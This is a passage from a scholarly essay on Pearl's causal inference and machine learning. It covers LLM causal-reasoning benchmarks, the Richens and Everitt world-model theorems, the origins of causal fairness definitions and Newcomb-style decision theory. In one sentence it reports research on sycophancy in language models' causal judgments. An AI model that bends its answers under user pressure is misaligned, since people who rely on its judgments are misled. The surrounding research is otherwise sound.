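He still denied that language models had a causal model of their own. In 2023 he predicted that ChatGPT, which had solved the firing squad problem, would need prompting from scratch on an inoculation problem with the same causal structure. In the podcast he proposed a harder test, which was to give a system raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, let it run some experiments, and see whether it could work as an automated scientist. He thought that language models could not do this without articles from the internet. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues had similarly argued in *Understanding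 Causality with Large Language Models* (2023) that the models could relay existing causal knowledge, like a panel of experts, but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily.

### Tests of causal reasoning

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) cite a 2023 paper by Emre Kıcıman and others as evidence that language models can reach state-of-the-art accuracy on causal reasoning benchmarks. They add that how the models do this is disputed. Benchmarks about familiar causes can't resolve the dispute, because the answers may be in a model's training data. Two other tests from 2023 were designed to separate reasoning from knowledge.

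*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 problems about when it is valid to infer causation from correlation. A problem might state that A and B are independent, that each correlates with C, and that there are no other variables. It follows that A causes C, because only a collider produces this pattern. If A and B were instead correlated, but independent once we hold C fixed, that conclusion would not follow, because a chain and a fork would both fit.

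Several language models did badly on such problems. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, broke each problem into fixed sub-questions that followed the steps of the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery. They put the questions to the model one at a time and included its earlier answers in each new prompt. This improved the results of all five models they tried, and the gains held when the variables' names or the wording changed. It seems these models could carry out many of the steps but did not organise them well on their own.

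CLadder, by Zhijing Jin and others, is a set of questions based on Pearl's idea of a causal inference engine. A program picks a causal graph and some probabilities, computes the answer to a question from one of the three levels of Pearl's ladder of causation, and turns the problem into a short story with a yes-or-no question. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that the original set had 10,000 questions and was very hard for language models. The CLadder work also proposed a step-by-step prompting method called CausalCoT.

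Three years later, the newest models did far better. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and tested models of different ages on them. "With reasoning" in the table means the model worked through intermediate steps before it answered. The right-hand column covers counterfactuals in systems with no randomness, like the firing squad. Guessing would score about 50%.

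| | All questions | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 91.7% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% |

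GPT-5.5 with reasoning also scored 94% on a version of CLadder without common-sense content and 95% on one whose causal relations defy common sense. Pearl's prediction about inoculations therefore looks wrong for recent models, which can answer questions about the same causal structures when the descriptions are unfamiliar.

Clarke and colleagues do not accept that any of this is causal reasoning. The random forest in the last row is a simple classifier that they trained on surface features, such as the question's length, its first two probabilities and whether it contains words like "increase". It does no causal reasoning, yet it beat every language model that answered without reasoning. CLadder's generator leaves patterns in its questions. A classifier can answer many questions about average treatment effects by comparing the first two probabilities, even when the question gives seven.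 For questions about collider bias, the right answer depends only on whether the wording is positive or negative.

Models could have learned such patterns from the many copies of CLadder online. Four open models that had probably not been trained on it initially scored between 52% and 64%. All four passed 80% after training on 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. A causal question may have no unique answer without its background conditions and the description of the graph, but removing them lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. With some or all of the probabilities removed, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy over repeated trials from 100% to about 0%.

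These experiments show that a program can do well on CLadder without causal reasoning, and that GPT-5.2 was erratic when it answered without reasoning. They don't show that the best scores came from shortcuts, because a model that guesses well when part of a question is missing may still use that part when it is there. In many of CLadder's stories the effect always runs in the same direction, so a well-informed guesser would beat chance without being given any numbers.

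Surface patterns also don't easily explain the right-hand column of the table. The random forest did no better than chance on deterministic counterfactuals, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 93% with reasoning, more than 20 points above their scores without it. The simpler explanation is that the models were working out the answers, though the forest may have missed subtler patterns.

Clarke and colleagues' most surprising result comes from CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, with or without reasoning, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. Because the commercial models all scored near chance, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6, something in the set-up may be responsible, perhaps the "one-word prompt" they received. If they were merely weaker on unfamiliar questions, one would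 expect the newer models to do at least somewhat better. The forest's success also suggests that CounterBench, like CLadder, has surface patterns.

Some failures have little to do with causal knowledge. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, improved models' causal judgments without retraining them, and concluded that much of the problem was how they answer under pressure. Together, the tests show that recent models can answer many formal questions from all three levels of the ladder, but they do not show how reliably the models would do so outside the benchmarks.

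### Learning to experiment from records

A system that learns only from text or recordings never acts during training. Andrew Lampinen and others concluded in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) that such a system can still learn a strategy for experimenting, and that once it can act, it can use this strategy to discover causal relationships its training data didn't contain.

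Suppose a learner is trained on recordings of people in rooms with several levers, one of which opens the door. In each room, the person tries the levers in turn, sees which one works, and then uses only that one. The learner can't predict from the recordings which lever will work in a new room, but if it has learned to try each lever and remember the result, it can find out. This is compatible with the ladder of causation, because the information about the new room comes from the learner's own interventions.

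Lampinen and colleagues found that passive learning of this kind worked in various settings, particularly when the data included explanations in words. That matters for language models because people often write down why they tried something and what they concluded. The researchers relied on some simplifying assumptions and did not settle whether agents could learn such strategies without them. They also expected active training to produce more robust strategies, and they did not claim that confounding stops being a problem for passive learners.

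The result weakens Pearl's original argument in another way, because a data set that contains no answer to a causal question may still contain examples of how to find one.

### Why a robust agent must have learned causes

The theory has moved in Pearl's favour, though in a form that he had not argued for. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, asked whether an agent has to learn a causal model to cope with distribution shift, or whether other regularities might be enough. They described the agent's task with a causal influence diagram that has a single decision and a single quantity to maximise, the utility. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

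- The decision does not affect the variables in the environment that influence the utility. Labelling a photograph meets this condition, but playing chess does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so no single decision is right in all circumstances.
- The agent decides optimally under a very large set of shifts. A shift may fix a variable's value, alter it by some rule that ignores the other variables, or choose between several such changes at random. The set covers every environmental variable, including ones the agent can't see. The agent knows which shift has occurred but has no chance to retrain.

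Anyone who knows the agent's utility function and its decisions under all these shifts can work out the causal graph, and its probabilities, for every variable that influences the utility. Exceptions exist, but they have zero probability, as with the theorem about the ladder.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an inspector must pass or reject metal parts without seeing them, and earns a point for passing a sound part or rejecting a cracked one. The inspector knows that heat-treated parts crack 20% of the time and untreated parts 60% of the time. We don't know these figures and want to infer them from the inspector's decisions.

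We tell the inspector that a share q of the parts are heat-treated and that somebody has deliberately cracked the rest. The probability that a part is cracked is then 0.2q + (1 − q). When q is small the inspector rejects, and when q is large the inspector passes. The switch comes where the probability is one half, at q = 0.625. Having seen the switch there, we can solve

0.625 × P(cracked | do(heat-treated)) + 0.375 = 0.5,

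which gives 20%. For the other figure, we mix untreated parts with parts that somebody has made sound. The inspector now switches at q = 5/6, and 0.5 ÷ (5/6) gives 60%. The two figures differ, so heat treatment affects cracking. Repeating this for every variable yields the whole graph.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt extended the theorem to agents whose utility is always within some fixed amount of the best possible. An inspector who switched at q = 0.6 instead of 0.625 would lose at most 0.04 points per part, and we would infer 17% instead of 20%. When the loss is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to it, and the model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions under such shifts.

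The theorem applies to any agent, however its designers built or trained it, but its robustness assumption is extremely strong. No existing system has been shown to decide well under every intervention on every relevant variable. An agent that did so would already have the information to answer a vast number of questions from the second level of the ladder, so it is not very surprising that those answers determine the rest of that level. It is more surprising how little we need to observe, since a single choice between passing and rejecting can reveal relations among variables that the inspector never sees.

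"Learned a causal model" here means only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as the model. The theorem applies equally whether the inspector reasons about heat and metal or consults an enormous list of instructions. It also does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent. If the training data and the learner's built-in assumptions do not determine the causal graph, no method, including invariant risk minimisation, can achieve this kind of robustness.

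Separate evidence suggests that networks can form usable models of the process that produces their data. Richens and Everitt cite work by Kenneth Li and others on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. When they altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in training.

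### Agents with many goals

The 2024 theorem does not cover agents whose actions change their surroundings, as those of most robots and software agents do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies such agents in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in, and each action leads to a new state with some fixed probability. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities.

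The agent must achieve goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in order, such as going to one room and then another, or either of two such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If an action really leads from one state to another with probability P, then an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

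√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle 51 sub-goals, and about 0.01 if it can handle 5,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have learned an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

The proof again relies on choices, this time between two mutually exclusive goals. For instance, we could ask a robot to choose either that a faulty door opens at most k times in 100 attempts or that it opens more than k times. If the door opens 70% of the time, a competent robot will switch from the second goal to the first as k rises past about 70.

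Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The result does not hold for agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action, because even a perfect agent's choices then need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

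A world model in this sense contains less information than a causal graph. It predicts what an action will do, which is information from the second level of the ladder, but it may not specify how two parts of the same state affect each other. If pressing a button always turns on a lamp and a fan together, an agent can use the button perfectly without knowing whether the lamp's circuit drives the fan or the reverse. The agent would need to know this if somebody cut one of the wires. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

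They also note two limits of their theorem. It shows that the agent's decisions contain a world model, but not that the agent plans with it, and it assumes the agent can see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the second limit.

### Three versions of the claim

"Machine learning needs causality" can mean that people must build causal models into their systems, that capable systems must learn causal models in some form, or that researchers need causal models to analyse systems. The evidence for these three claims differs a great deal.

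Later evidence has counted most against the claim that people must supply the causal models. Language models answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals although nobody gave them a causal graph or the do-calculus. Some authors still consider this insignificant. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues from Pearl's views that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations, but Pearl's concession about text greatly weakens that argument.

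Explicit models may still be useful. Sgouritsa and colleagues got better answers by guiding language models through a causal algorithm, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a language model to simulate the environments in which agents act. The paper cites the 2025 theorem as a reason to do so. But the theorem can equally support training only for general ability, because every sufficiently general agent would then learn a world model anyway. Neither theorem establishes which approach works better in practice.

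The claim that capable systems must learn causal models in some form has much stronger support than it had in 2018. The work of Richens, Everitt and their colleagues fills part of the gap between the theorem about observational data and Pearl's forecast about intelligence by connecting causal knowledge with success at decisions. But their results apply only to agents that are robust or general in a demanding sense, and neither theorem covers counterfactuals, the top level of the ladder. The claim is also broad, since "in some form" could mean anything from an explicit graph to information spread through billions of parameters. Pearl's test with raw data would be a good way to find out how far an actual system has got, provided the answer was not already in its training text.

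Researchers could need causal models to analyze AI systems whether or not the systems themselves contain them. Richens and Everitt point to formal definitions of harm, deception, intent and incentives that use causal models, and to fairness methods that require them. Critics have doubted that these definitions and methods are practical, because the right causal model is usually hard to find. Richens and Everitt reply that one could extract it from a sufficiently capable agent. However, their procedure requires knowing the agent's decisions under a huge range of interventions, and they have tried it only on small simulated problems.

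"Need" is too strong for this version of the claim too. Clarke and colleagues deleted one part of a question at a time to see how the model's answer changed. They were intervening on the model's input, and they didn't need a causal graph to do it. A graph is more useful when such experiments are impossible or when the concept in question is causal, as in the claim that an applicant's race led to a refusal.

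## Where did fairness researchers get their causal models?

Most of the people who brought causal graphs into fairness research took them directly from Judea Pearl's technical books and papers. Several had worked on causal inference for years before they wrote about fairness. They also finished their first fairness papers before Pearl took his criticism of machine learning to the public, so his public criticism can't have prompted those papers.

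### Searching old decisions for discrimination

The earliest attempts came from data mining, the search for patterns in large databases. Some data-mining researchers worked on "discrimination discovery", examining records of past decisions, such as loan decisions, for signs of illegal discrimination. In 2014 Koray Mancuhan and Chris Clifton proposed using Pearl's Bayesian networks for this, but an arrow in such a network doesn't necessarily represent a cause. Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues pointed this out in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (2015) and proposed a method meant to be causal.

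They argued that the law already treats discrimination as a causal matter, since a claimant has to connect the outcome with a protected characteristic such as race. But they didn't use Pearl's models. They used a theory by the philosopher Patrick Suppes, in which an event is a "prima facie" cause of another if it happens earlier and raises the other's probability:

P(effect | cause) > P(effect | no cause).

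The user states which attributes come first in time (sex comes before income, for example). A program then deletes every arrow that fails the test and uses a statistical score to remove more, leaving a simple graph.

This is very different from Pearl's do(X = x). In the drug example, patients who take the drug recover less often than those who don't, so the test would reject the drug as a cause of recovery, even though it helps both severely and mildly ill patients. Bonchi and colleagues expected some false causes to pass the test and relied on the scoring step to remove them. However, no step restores a true cause that the test has wrongly rejected.

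Bilal Qureshi and others used the potential outcomes framework in *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* (2016). They estimated each person's propensity score, which here is the probability that someone with given characteristics belongs to the protected group. Comparing people with similar scores balances the measured characteristics of the two groups. The raw gap between groups often overstated discrimination against women in a standard set of income records, but understated discrimination in data on black-majority communities.

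Lu Zhang, Xintao Wu and their co-authors were the closest to Pearl. They defined discrimination by the paths in a causal graph. In their definition, as *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) gives it, direct discrimination is the effect that travels along the single arrow from the protected attribute to the decision. Indirect discrimination travels along the causal paths that pass through "redlining" attributes, such as a postcode that stands in for race. According to Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Wu's group had based an analysis on Pearl's direct and indirect effects by 2016. (Bareinboim's co-author is Junzhe Zhang, a different person.)

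### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness* appeared in March 2017 and became the best-known of these papers. Kusner and colleagues call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other observed characteristics, U the unobserved background factors and Ŷ the prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if

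P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y, all observed values x and a, and every other value a′ that A could take. Both sides use the same facts about the person to work out U. The left side gives the predictions for the person's actual group. The right side gives the predictions if someone had set A to a′ and everything that depends on A had changed with it.

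The main example in "Counterfactual Fairness" is an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of a certain racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that charges extra for red cars will therefore overcharge members of this group.

Suppose a score X measures a driver's taste for red cars, and X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of the group and 0 otherwise, and U is aggressiveness. A member with X = 3 must have U = 2, and would have had X = 2 outside the group. A price based on X is unfair because it would have been lower for the same driver outside the group. A price based on X − A is fair because it depends only on aggressiveness, which is 2 either way.

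The insurer needs to know the driver's race to calculate the fair price, and the common precaution of leaving race out makes the price unfair. Using race could cause legal trouble, though, because the doctrine of disparate treatment, as Zhang and Bareinboim explain, prohibits any use of the protected attribute in a decision.

Fairness researchers got nearly all their causal tools from Judea Pearl. Kusner and colleagues took the definition of a causal model from his book *Causality* (2000), and the three steps of abduction, action and prediction from a 2016 introductory textbook he wrote with Madelyn Glymour and Nicholas Jewell. They also needed counterfactuals, the top level of his ladder of causation. If they had only required average predictions to be equal under do(A = a) and do(A = a′), a system could have met the requirement while discriminating strongly against half the population and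 strongly in favour of the other half.

The textbook already had an example about discrimination, in which a woman sues a company that refused to hire her. In the notation above, Pearl and his co-authors computed

P(Ŷ_{A←a′} ≠ y | X = x, A = a, Ŷ = y),

the probability that the company would have decided differently had she belonged to another group, given that it turned her down. Kusner and colleagues objected that this example runs together the prediction Ŷ and the outcome Y. For a loan, Y is whether the client defaults and Ŷ is what the lender decides. The distinction matters in machine learning because past discrimination can affect Y itself, for instance by keeping people out of work, and a program trained to predict Y will reproduce it. Their definition also leaves out the condition on the decision already made. It turns a question about one past refusal into a requirement that a programmer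 can impose on every future prediction.

They described their work as "the first explicitly causal approach to address fairness". That was wrong for the field as a whole, given the earlier work of Bonchi, Zhang, Wu and others, but it is easier to defend if the claim is only about defining fair predictions for individuals. They had probably not come across that earlier work, since their reference list includes none of the data-mining papers above. They did cite Simon DeDeo, who had argued in 2014 that work on fairness must deal properly with causality, and they noted that another group had independently introduced a different causal approach.

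Ricardo Silva is the clearest link between Kusner and colleagues' *Counterfactual Fairness* and causal inference. He had already published on causal inference, and he helped organise the "What If?" workshop at NeurIPS three months before the paper appeared. In Silva (2024), *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, he recalls that Philip Dawid, who wrote "Beware of the DAG!", used to work a couple of doors away from him at University College London. Kusner and colleagues cite Dawid's attack on the use of counterfactuals when they concede that even experiments on every variable could not confirm their structural equations.

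### Proxies and paths

The other group, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, published *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* in June 2017. Five of the paper's six authors worked at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and knew causal inference. Two of them, Bernhard Schölkopf and Dominik Janzing, had helped organise the 2008 causality workshop at NIPS. The sixth author, Moritz Hardt of Berkeley, specialised in fairness and knew its open problems.

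One of those problems came from Hardt's earlier work. In 2016, he and two colleagues had described two situations that seem morally different but produce exactly the same data. Kilbertus and colleagues drew a causal graph for each. In one graph, group membership influences a feature X_1, which alone determines the outcome. In the other, group membership influences the outcome directly, the outcome influences a feature X_2, and X_1 is the sum of X_2 and group membership.

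With suitable numbers, both graphs give the same joint distribution, and the best prediction equals X_1 in both. That prediction is acceptable in the first situation if X_1 is legitimate to consider, but in the second it draws on group membership itself. No criterion based only on the data can distinguish the two, for the same reason that association does not determine the effects of interventions.

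Kilbertus and colleagues wrote that Pearl's causal account of Simpson's paradox had inspired their answer. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) also traces causal reasoning about discrimination back to that account. Their answer was to label some variables in the graph. A "resolving" variable is one through which the protected attribute may legitimately influence the decision. A "proxy", such as a person's name, is one that should have no influence. A predictor R avoids proxy discrimination if

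P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for all values p and p′ of the proxy P. This is a condition on interventions, so it requires less than counterfactual fairness does. They knew of *Counterfactual Fairness* by the time they wrote, but thought that modelling counterfactuals for each individual was a delicate task. They said they had done their research independently of Bonchi, of Zhang and Wu, and of a paper that had appeared a month earlier.

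*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2017), by Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser, defines discrimination as an effect along "disallowed" paths. Shpitser had been Pearl's doctoral student, and had written with him the 2008 paper that set out the three levels of the ladder. When a construction firm hires, for instance, sex is allowed to affect the decision through a strength test, but not directly or through the number of children an applicant has. Which paths to disallow depends on the job and can't be derived from the mathematics.

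Nabi and Shpitser presented this as a generalisation of Pearl's view and named Zhang and Wu's work as the closest to their own. When the data could not determine the effect along a path, Zhang and Wu's group had removed arrows from the graph until the data could. Nabi and Shpitser criticised this as "redefining success".

Their legal argument came from Pearl as well. In his book, he had quoted a 1996 opinion from a US appeals court, which asks whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". For a woman, this means the decision the employer would have made had she been a man with the qualifications she has as a woman:

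Y(G = 1, C(G = 0)),

where G is 1 for men and 0 for women, and C is the applicant's qualifications. Mediation analysis already used this quantity to define direct effects, so causal inference had a formal definition of discrimination years before fairness researchers needed one. Pearl was not its only source. Nabi and Shpitser write in the notation of potential outcomes, credit the definition of direct effects to a 1992 paper by James Robins and Sander Greenland, and thank Robins for conversations about fairness.

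Elias Bareinboim, another of Pearl's former doctoral students, wrote *Fairness in Decision-Making* with Junzhe Zhang in November 2017. They imagined a company that hires only well-educated people, in a society where education makes people less religious. Religious applicants get fewer jobs, although religion has no effect on hiring. Pearl's measures of direct and indirect effects are both zero in this case, because the gap comes entirely from a common cause. Zhang and Bareinboim extended his mediation formula to cover it. If all the equations are linear, the formula is

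observed gap = direct effect + indirect effect + spurious effect.

The general case has similar terms but subtracts the direct effect, measured in the reverse direction. They cited Mancuhan and Clifton, Bonchi, Zhang and Wu, Kusner, and Kilbertus, so the separate lines of work had been brought together by the end of 2017.

Fairness researchers took their method from Pearl's work but had to supply the causal graphs themselves. To predict first-year marks at law school, Kusner and colleagues assumed that a hidden variable called "knowledge" influences a student's earlier grades, entrance test and first-year marks, and that race and sex also influence all three. They estimated this variable for 21,790 students and used it to make their predictions. To predict which defendants would reoffend, Nabi and Shpitser assumed "for illustration" that using previous convictions is fair. Kilbertus and colleagues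 listed the need for a valid graph as a limitation and ran no experiments.

### Why 2017?

The dates rule out Pearl's popular case as the origin of this work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | First version of the paper by Bonchi and colleagues |
| March 2017 | *Counterfactual Fairness* |
| May 2017 | First version of the paper by Nabi and Shpitser |
| June 2017 | First version of the paper by Kilbertus and colleagues |
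| November 2017 | First version of the paper by Zhang and Bareinboim |
| December 2017 | Pearl speaks at the workshop in Long Beach |
| January 2018 | Pearl revises his report on the limits of machine learning |
| May 2018 | *The Book of Why* |

Researchers had written all of these fairness papers before Pearl's campaign started, including those by Nabi and Shpitser and by Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), which only came out in conference proceedings in 2018. The campaign may have brought the papers more readers.

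A better explanation for the timing is a dispute over how to measure fairness, which began in 2016 when the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, of racial bias. According to *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018), ProPublica showed that COMPAS violated "equalised odds", which requires that among people with the same actual outcome, each group gets the same predictions. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores were "calibrated", meaning that among people with the same score, each group reoffends at the same rate.

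Both sides could be right. Consider an invented program that labels people as high or low risk, and two groups of 100 people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 75 | 25 |
| Of these, reoffended | 45 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 25 | 75 |
| Of these, reoffended | 5 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| Did not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 30 (60%) | 10 (14%) |

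The labels mean the same thing in both groups, so the program is calibrated. But someone who does not reoffend is over four times as likely to get the high-risk label in the first group as in the second. Jon Kleinberg and others, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved in 2016 that no program can satisfy both criteria unless its predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

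Causal models gave researchers a way to argue about which criterion mattered, if either did. Kusner and colleagues reasoned that if the groups reoffend at different rates and nothing confounds the comparison, then group membership is a cause of reoffending. They would then predict only the part of the outcome that group membership does not cause. That part has the same rate in each group, so the two criteria no longer conflict. But this changes what is being predicted, so it doesn't help anyone who still needs to predict actual reoffending.

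Nabi and Shpitser objected instead that statistical criteria can miss discrimination. In their invented data, an employer discriminates against people with criminal convictions but still hires 6.0% of them, compared with 5.2% of people without convictions, because most of those with convictions are men and the employer prefers men. If convictions were assigned at random, the employer would hire 3.5% of people with a conviction and 12.5% of those without.

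The evidence that the problems found in 2016 prompted the causal work is strongest for Kilbertus and colleagues, who called Hardt's result a starting point for their investigation. Kusner and colleagues discuss the conflict between criteria at length, and Nabi and Shpitser thank Chouldechova for conversations. There was also political pressure. The introduction to Bonchi's paper cites a 2014 White House report on the harm that data analysis could do, and the introduction to *Counterfactual Fairness* cites a 2016 report on the same subject. Fairness researchers needed new ideas for their problem, and people trained in causal inference already had suitable ones.

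### Can anyone intervene on race or sex?

Many of these definitions depend on what would have happened if a person's race or sex had been different. Critics object that this may have no clear meaning, because nobody can set a person's race the way a doctor sets a dose.

The difficulty was known long before the fairness papers. In 1995 Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, considered the claim that a person's sex causes breast cancer. They allowed such claims only with reference to a decision that could change the supposed cause, so a causal claim about sex is incomplete until it specifies the change. Sex may well be a cause of breast cancer if the decision is whether to perform genetic surgery at conception, but it may not be if the decision is whether to perform a sex-change operation at birth.

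Kusner and colleagues replied that intervening on race is shorthand for many more specific interventions, which may each be possible alone but not all together. They thought it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They also pointed to experiments in which researchers changed the race that employers perceived by putting randomly chosen names on job applications.

Kilbertus and colleagues built a similar idea into their definition. They intervene on proxies, such as a name or the language a person speaks at home, and never on race itself. This makes the intervention much clearer but limits what the definition covers. Changing the name on an application tests how an employer treats it, but doesn't show how the applicant's schooling would have differed had she grown up as a member of another group. Counterfactual fairness usually depends on such differences.

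Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar, and Lily Hu, a philosopher, made a deeper objection in 2019 and 2020. They argued that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. Suppose that part of being a woman in some society is being expected to look after children. A graph with an arrow from sex to that expectation then treats part of sex as an effect of sex. The graph also violates autonomy, since nobody could change the expectation without changing what "sex" means. Kusner's reply about shorthand does not answer this objection, because it assumes that we can separate race or sex from the things it influences.

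Silva was still impatient in 2024 with the original objection that race and sex cannot be causes. He called it an "old favorite zombie" and repeated another author's remark that many of the statisticians who make it have worked for the Educational Testing Service. That organisation has an interest in denying that race or sex affects anyone's score on the SAT, a college entrance test. The remark is about motives and doesn't answer the argument. But if race could not be a cause in any sense, it would be hard to say what a victim of racial discrimination is complaining about. The objection is most damaging to definitions that imagine a whole life lived in another group, and least damaging to those that change only what a decision-maker sees.

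## Where did safety researchers get their causal models?

Safety researchers, like Kusner and colleagues, took causal graphs mainly from Pearl's book *Causality*. Fairness researchers needed a definition of discrimination, while the people in AI safety who first turned to Pearl were asking how a rational agent should choose. They had started by 2010, six years before the first "What If?" workshop, so they can't have got the idea from the NeurIPS workshops or Pearl's public campaign. In 2019 researchers at DeepMind combined Pearl's methods with an older kind of diagram from decision analysis, and this became the basis of a longer research programme.

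### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists usually say that a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that made this disagreement famous, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

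In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1 million if the predictor expects you to take only box B, and nothing if it expects you to take both. The contents are fixed before you choose. Should you take both boxes or only box B?

Evidential decision theory weights outcomes by P(outcome | action), which is on the first level of Pearl's ladder of causation, and causal decision theory weights them by P(outcome | do(action)), which is on the second. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. By the evidential calculation, taking only box B is worth $990,000 on average and taking both boxes is worth $11,000. By the causal calculation, your choice can't affect what is already in box B, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the chance that box B is full. If that chance is 50%, for example, taking box B alone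 is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000.

A causal graph makes the disagreement easy to see. Your state of mind before the game influences both the prediction and your choice, so it confounds them, just as severity confounded drug-taking and recovery. The operation do(action) cuts the arrow from your state of mind to your choice, so your choice no longer carries any information about the box.

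In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists take both boxes and nearly always leave with $1,000. But their method works better in other cases. In one hypothetical example, a gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Gum protects both groups, yet people who chew it die more often overall because most of them have the gene. An agent that relies on the overall association will avoid gum, while a causal agent will chew it.

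### Surgery on a computation

Both examples are from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). He had helped found the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wanted a rule under which an agent would take only box B and also chew the gum. He devoted a chapter to Pearl's formalism, called Pearl's arguments for it "extremely compelling", and then added to it.

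Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are both about to multiply 678 by 987, and you know only that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. Even if you had inspected every part of both machines, you would expect them to show the same number, and you could learn what one displays by looking at the other. An ordinary causal graph can't represent this. It links the machines only through a common cause, such as the factory that made them, and knowing the physical state of both machines blocks that path, so the graph implies that the displays are independent. Yudkowsky therefore added a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display.

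Yudkowsky treated decisions in the same way. If the predictor simulates the agent, the agent and the simulation run the same computation, like the two calculators. His graph has a node for the output of that computation, with one arrow to the agent's choice and another to the simulation's choice. The simulation's choice determines whether box B is full. A timeless agent performs the surgery on the shared node instead of on its own action. Setting the node to "only box B" fills the box, and setting it to "both" leaves it empty, so the agent takes only box B.

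An agent using the same method chews the gum, which is the right answer. The gene influences which computation a person runs but not what a given computation outputs, so changing the output doesn't change the gene.

This goes well beyond anything in Pearl's book. An experimenter could, in principle, intervene on a drug or a price, but nobody can change the output of a fixed computation, such as the product of 678 and 987. Yudkowsky wrote that the new arrows represent our uncertainty about a calculation, not a physical influence, and he left open how to assign probabilities to such results. He also accepted that no observation could settle the dispute between the theories, since they differ only on what would follow from decisions the agent doesn't make. One of his main arguments for his own theory was that agents who follow it end up with the million.

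Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares later submitted a paper on a successor, functional decision theory, to a philosophy journal, which rejected it. One of the referees published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*, explaining why he thought the theory was wrong.

The theory made Pearl's graphs familiar to people who worried about AI. They saw Newcomb's problem as more than a curiosity, because a computer program can face someone who has a copy of it.

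### Teaching Pearl on LessWrong

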